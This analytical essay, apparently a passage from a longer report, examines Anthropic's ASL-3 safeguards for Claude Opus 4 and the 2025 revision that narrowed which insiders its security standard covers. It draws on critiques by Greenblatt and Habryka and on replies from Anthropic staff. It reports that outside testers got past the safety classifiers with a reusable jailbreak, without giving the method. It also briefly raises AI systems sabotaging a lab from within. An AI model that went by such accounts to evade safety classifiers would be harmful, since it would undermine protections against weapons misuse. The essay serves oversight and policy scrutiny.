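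Anthropic expected that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in five to ten. Over a two-month project, that could still mean 6–12 days of access. The estimate is reassuring only if novices need steady help. Anthropic admits that someone might get a usable plan quickly and carry it out without further help, but it provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis.

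Soon after the release, Adam Gleave of the research group FAR AI reported that its testers had got past the input classifier with a simple, reusable method and had little trouble with the output classifier. This reportedly took them six hours, which suggests that the 33-hour minimum from the challenge was a poor guide to the released system. How much this weakens Anthropic's case depends on how complete and accurate the model's answers were.

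### What Anthropic told the public

In the system card, Anthropic disclosed scores that don't fit neatly with its decisions, and in the safeguards report it gave reasons to doubt its tests. The main failing is that the announcement, the simplest account, was also the least accurate about what the policy required. Someone who read only the announcement could easily conclude that Anthropic had volunteered for ASL-3.

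Kaplan gave a more alarming account to TIME. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo quotes him as saying that someone could try to make "something like COVID" and that Anthropic's modelling suggested this might be possible. Kaplan also said that Opus 4 helped novices significantly more than Google search or earlier models. The interview omitted that every participant in the planning trial had made critical errors. Kaplan did explain the uncertainty well, saying that Anthropic did not know the model was risky but could not rule it out.

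Kaplan also said in the interview that the safeguards were meant to block biological weapons that might cause a pandemic, not all biological weapons. A spokesperson told Perrigo that the bounty programme had uncovered one universal jailbreak, which Anthropic had fixed, and that the researcher who found it received $25,000. In the safeguards report, Anthropic refers to "a small number" of potentially effective jailbreaks from the bounty and other testing combined.

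Several important records stayed private:

- the dates on which Amodei and Kaplan decided that they could not clear Opus 4 and approved its safeguards;
- the full Capability Report and the internal team's critique of it;
- any comments from the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust;
- the detailed threat models behind the safeguards;
- the full explanation of how the safeguards meet the standard on other companies' platforms.

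Anthropic has good reason to withhold the threat models, which could help an attacker, and it shared its complete assessment of weapons risks with its outside testers. The date of the capability decision is probably the most important omission, because the duty to have ASL-3 security began with that decision and Anthropic narrowed the security standard on 14 May. Publishing the date seems unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. Comments from the board or the Trust would show whether anyone outside management had questioned the decision.

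Anthropic promised to keep studying whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. The system card's changelog, which runs to 2 September 2025, lists only small corrections and no change in the model's status. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy kept the ASL-3 protections as a minimum for later models that could help novices with chemical or biological weapons.

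## Version 2.2: which insiders the security standard covers

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4. It changed a single footnote, narrowing the group of insiders against whom the company must protect its model weights. Anthropic had to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard to release Opus 4, so critics asked whether it had lowered the standard because it couldn't meet the earlier version.

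### The old and new footnotes

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) both include "internal employees" in the ASL-3 Security Standard's list of attackers. In Version 2.2, Anthropic changed the footnote that gives the exceptions to this term.

| | Version 2.1, from 31 March | Version 2.2, from 14 May |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that Anthropic must mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
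| Insiders outside the standard | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Basic insider | No definition | Someone without persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights |
| Sophisticated insider | No definition | Someone who has persistent access to such systems or can request time-limited access |

Version 2.2 classifies insiders as "sophisticated" or "basic" by their access rather than their skill. A junior engineer who can request an hour on a system that processes model weights is a sophisticated insider, while an expert hacker in the sales department who can't is a basic one. The definitions overlap, because an employee who could request access but hasn't done so fits both. Anthropic presumably means to exclude such people from the standard, since otherwise the words "can request" would have no effect.

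Version 2.2 changes fairly little for state-compromised insiders, because the main text of version 2.1 already excluded state programmes that target Anthropic through "insider compromise". The larger change concerns people with access who act for themselves, a competitor or a criminal group.

Version 2.1 didn't promise protection against every insider, because it covered only "most" insider risk. Anthropic seems to rely on this in the changelog, where it writes that the old text "explicitly" excluded only state-compromised insiders. But insiders with access to the weights are the best placed to steal them, and it is hard to see how a company could address most of the risk of insider theft without covering these people.

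### Anthropic's reasons

On its page of policy updates, Anthropic calls version 2.2 "a minor revision" and states what the revision excludes. It disclosed this change better than the withdrawn promise in version 2.1. The edit is minor in length, but it means the standard no longer covers an entire class of potential thieves.

The changelog gives a separate reason for each threshold that requires ASL-3 security. For CBRN-3, Anthropic worries about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thinks that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to cause this, and that the few employees who might be able to steal a model don't significantly affect the risk.

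The comparison with jailbreaks seems reasonable, but a theft could do more lasting damage because Anthropic can't recall a stolen copy the way it can repair its classifiers after a jailbreak. In its activation report, published with Opus 4, Anthropic writes that stolen weights could give attackers the "persistent and unfettered access" that its threat model is about. The small number of potential thieves makes theft less likely, but many people could still use the model if a thief sold or published it.

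For AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher, Anthropic argues that the danger generally comes from AI systems sabotaging the company from within and doesn't depend on theft. This reason is odd because the threshold requires a standard whose purpose is to prevent theft. Either theft hardly matters at this threshold and the requirement makes little sense, or it does matter and Anthropic needs a better reason for excluding the people with access. Anthropic had ruled out this threshold for Opus 4, so the argument concerned later models.

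### The security controls at release

In the activation report, Anthropic describes a selection of more than 100 new security controls. Some mainly target outsiders, such as blocking unapproved software on staff computers. Others bear directly on insiders:

- Anyone who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access then expires automatically.
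- Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large, this should give its security team time to notice a theft.
- Staff get only the access their roles require, and some changes to sensitive code need additional review.
- Anthropic monitors access to the weights and sets up decoys to expose intruders.

The approval system and the limits on outbound data mainly restrain people who already have some access to the weights, and version 2.2 excludes these people from the security standard. Anthropic was therefore still working to stop them. The revision left these controls in place but removed the need to show that they were good enough against these insiders.

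In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic had proposed to replace persistent, high-privilege access to the weights with temporary access granted through an approval system. This is good security practice, but everyone who can request temporary access counts as a sophisticated insider under version 2.2.

Anthropic calls its limits on outbound data preliminary and expects them to make undetected theft very difficult only "over time". It also plans to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Outside auditors reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls and made suggestions that Anthropic calls important but doesn't describe.

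Anthropic reports that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related roles, just inside the 5–10% it had expected. The figure doesn't show how many of them worked on insider threats.

### Greenblatt's objections

Ryan Greenblatt criticised the revision on 23 May, the day after the release. He pointed out that Anthropic hadn't said how many employees the exclusion covered or explained what "systems that process model weights" meant. He guessed that the phrase included any way of working with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface. On that reading, the exclusion could cover a large share of Anthropic's technical staff.

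Greenblatt also argued that the change might weaken protection against outsiders. Criminal groups often break into an organisation by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own engineers may struggle to stop someone using an engineer's account. Version 2.2 still requires Anthropic to resist organised cybercriminals, and two-party approval should help, since one compromised account is then less likely to be enough. His point is about whether Anthropic can meet the remaining standard in practice, which people outside the company can't test.

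A less obvious drawback is weaker oversight by staff. Employees who understand security can judge the company's by how easily they could steal the weights themselves. If the policy doesn't aim to stop them, Greenblatt wrote, they will find it harder to tell whether the company is meeting its standard and to complain if it isn't.

Greenblatt rejected both of Anthropic's reasons. He argued that thieves might want a valuable model for purposes unrelated to weapons, and that it could then spread to people who want weapons. He also argued that better techniques for drawing out the model's abilities would make it more dangerous over time. Finally, he thought a model able to automate an entry-level researcher could seriously speed up AI research, so theft by a less careful developer would be dangerous.

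Greenblatt argued more broadly that ASL-3 security has to be adequate for every model until ASL-4 begins, not just for one that has barely crossed a threshold. For AI research, ASL-4 begins at "dramatic acceleration" of progress. He estimated that Anthropic might not require ASL-4 security until AI had sped up AI research about fivefold, and that measurement delays could postpone it further. He thought that AI R&D-4 should itself trigger ASL-4 security.

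This seems to be the most important objection to the policy, though not to the release of Opus 4. A security standard adequate for a model that might help novices make weapons could be far too weak for one that does much of a company's research. Greenblatt himself was "somewhat sympathetic" to the view that security isn't very important at the CBRN-3 threshold.

He made several other concessions. He appreciated the new safeguards and Anthropic's practice of publishing and explaining its revisions. He thought other companies had worse security commitments, and that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to need ASL-3 but had much weaker protections. He guessed that current models with no safeguards would cause about 50,000 expected deaths a year, which he contrasted with risks to humanity's existence. He didn't think a temporary lapse in security for Opus 4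 would matter much.

Greenblatt also accepted that strict security can slow research. It might, for example, require a second person to inspect all the code and commands someone runs on the weights, or cut offices off from the internet. Avoiding this slowdown is a plausible practical motive for Anthropic's change, though the changelog doesn't mention it.

### Whether Anthropic complied before 14 May

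Greenblatt's most serious suspicion was that Anthropic had already broken its policy. He asked why the company had changed the security standard if it met the old one.

He acknowledged that Anthropic could have complied in several ways. The possibilities depend on what protections it had and on when it decided that it couldn't clear Opus 4, the unpublished date on which its duty to have ASL-3 security began:

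| Decision that Anthropic couldn't clear Opus 4 | Security before 14 May | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Before 14 May | Met the old standard, perhaps at a cost Anthropic didn't want to keep paying | Yes |
| Before 14 May | Regular security fell short, but temporary measures made up the difference | Yes |
| Before 14 May | Fell short, with no adequate temporary measures | No |
| On or after 14 May | Could fall short of the old standard, because the duty hadn't begun | Yes |

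Compliance wouldn't necessarily reflect well on the company. Anthropic might have adopted temporary measures after a last-minute assessment found its security inadequate. A decision after 14 May would have come within eight days of the release. Greenblatt thought it would be bad to depend on such a late check, and hoped this hadn't happened. He wrote that it would be especially bad to delay the evaluations until a revision had lowered the standard.

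The timing suggests that Anthropic doubted it could show, or keep showing, that it met the old wording. It had to argue in its Safeguards Report that it met the standard, and "most insider risk" is a hard phrase to argue about. But the timing is only weak evidence of a breach, because the company could have had the same doubts and used temporary measures in the meantime.

Anthropic's records should settle the matter. Under version 2.2 and its predecessor, Amodei and Kaplan had to share any plan for interim measures with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Kaplan, as Responsible Scaling Officer, also had to notify the board promptly of any breach that posed a material risk. Anthropic promised to periodically release information about internal reports of possible breaches, but its page of policy updates has no such entry for 2025.

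Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied directly to Greenblatt. Its staff discussed the footnote publicly six months later, when replying to a different critic, but that exchange didn't cover whether the company had complied before 14 May.

### Whether cloud providers' staff are insiders

In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was breaking even the revised standard. The policy promises protection against "corporate espionage teams". Claude runs in Amazon and Google data centres, and in November 2025 Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host it too. He argued that a team at one of these companies, with a senior executive's support, could reach the machines that hold the weights and probably copy them.

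Habryka considered two exceptions that might excuse Anthropic. The policy excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop novel attacks, but he thought a company with physical access wouldn't need such an attack. It also excludes sophisticated insiders, but he took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's employees or, at most, its contractors. The policy separately requires Anthropic to document how models in third-party environments meet the same criteria.

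Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under Habryka's post that the company applies ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments and had made no exceptions for cloud providers, but he wouldn't discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later wrote to him that the May revision addressed his concerns. Anthropic's activation report supports part of Clinton's public reply, since it lists insider-threat protections and access approval among the controls that partners must have.

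Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, replied that the May revision put Habryka's scenario outside the policy. He read "insiders" as people with authorised access, including those at partner companies, and cited a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. He also doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that their executives would approve a theft at current levels of AI ability. Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that one of the three had a capable team, and about a 6% chance that any would think an attempt worthwhile within a year.

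Much of the argument was about how many people the exclusion covers:

| Reading of "sophisticated insider" | Size of the group |
|---|---|
| What Habryka and the people he consulted had expected | 50–100 people |
| Karnofsky's definition, as Habryka first understood it | 2,000–3,000 people |
| People at Anthropic or its partners with authorised access to the weights, as Karnofsky later explained | No figure, but Karnofsky thought most would be at Anthropic |

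Anthropic has not published its own estimate. The estimates differ so widely partly because the policy refers to access to "systems that process model weights", while Karnofsky meant authorised access to the weights themselves. Many more people can reach a machine in a data centre than have permission to use the weights on it. Karnofsky acknowledged the difference and said he had asked around and still wasn't sure why Anthropic had worded the policy that way.

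On Karnofsky's reading, someone at a cloud provider who can physically reach the machines but has no authorised access to the weights is not a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic must protect against that person. Karnofsky said his impression was that it did, but that this wasn't his decision and he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' security. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had such protection. He also objected that executives at competing companies might count as insiders if they had authorised access.

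Habryka's reading fits the text better, because the footnote is attached to "internal employees", which is a strange place to put an exception for another company's staff. That doesn't show that Anthropic breached the standard, which depends on security arrangements that Habryka and other outsiders couldn't inspect. He didn't think the company's choice was especially reckless, and his main concern was whether the policy meant anything. If a senior employee and a careful critic can't agree on whom a security promise covers, outsiders are unlikely to be able to check whether it has been kept.

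### What the 2026 versions did with the term

Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify the policy or revise it to fit the threats he considered important. He also said the exchange had made him more doubtful that such detailed rules were a good idea. The next version reflected those doubts more than it addressed Habryka's request.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops the list of which attackers ASL-3 security must stop and which it need not, along with the disputed footnote. It still uses the word "insiders" but doesn't define it. Anthropic explains in an appendix that it has found specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, mentions no clarification in its entries for the four updates after Version 3.0.

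Version 3.0 keeps Anthropic's ASL-3 protections as a minimum, including "a number of noteworthy security controls". This protects against a quiet reduction in the controls, but the policy no longer specifies which people they have to stop. For models that could help novices make weapons, the industry recommendations include precautions against "opportunistic theft", which is close to how Karnofsky had described the standard's purpose.

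The people excluded in May 2025 are now included in Anthropic's industry recommendations for the highest threshold, which covers AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. Anthropic recommends that developers ensure that even malicious employees "and other insiders" with the greatest access can't add much to the risk of a catastrophe. It says this will probably require controls on everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic does not commit to this recommendation itself, but its own plan for that threshold includes using AI to look for concerning behaviour by insiders, a term that now covers AI systems as well as people.

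According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at outside data-labelling companies gained access in April 2026 to models beyond their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic closed it on the day it found out. Nobody took any model weights, so this was not the kind of theft the ASL-3 Security Standard addresses. But the contractors worked for Anthropic's suppliers and had some legitimate access, and the policy no longer has a definition that would settle whether they were insiders.
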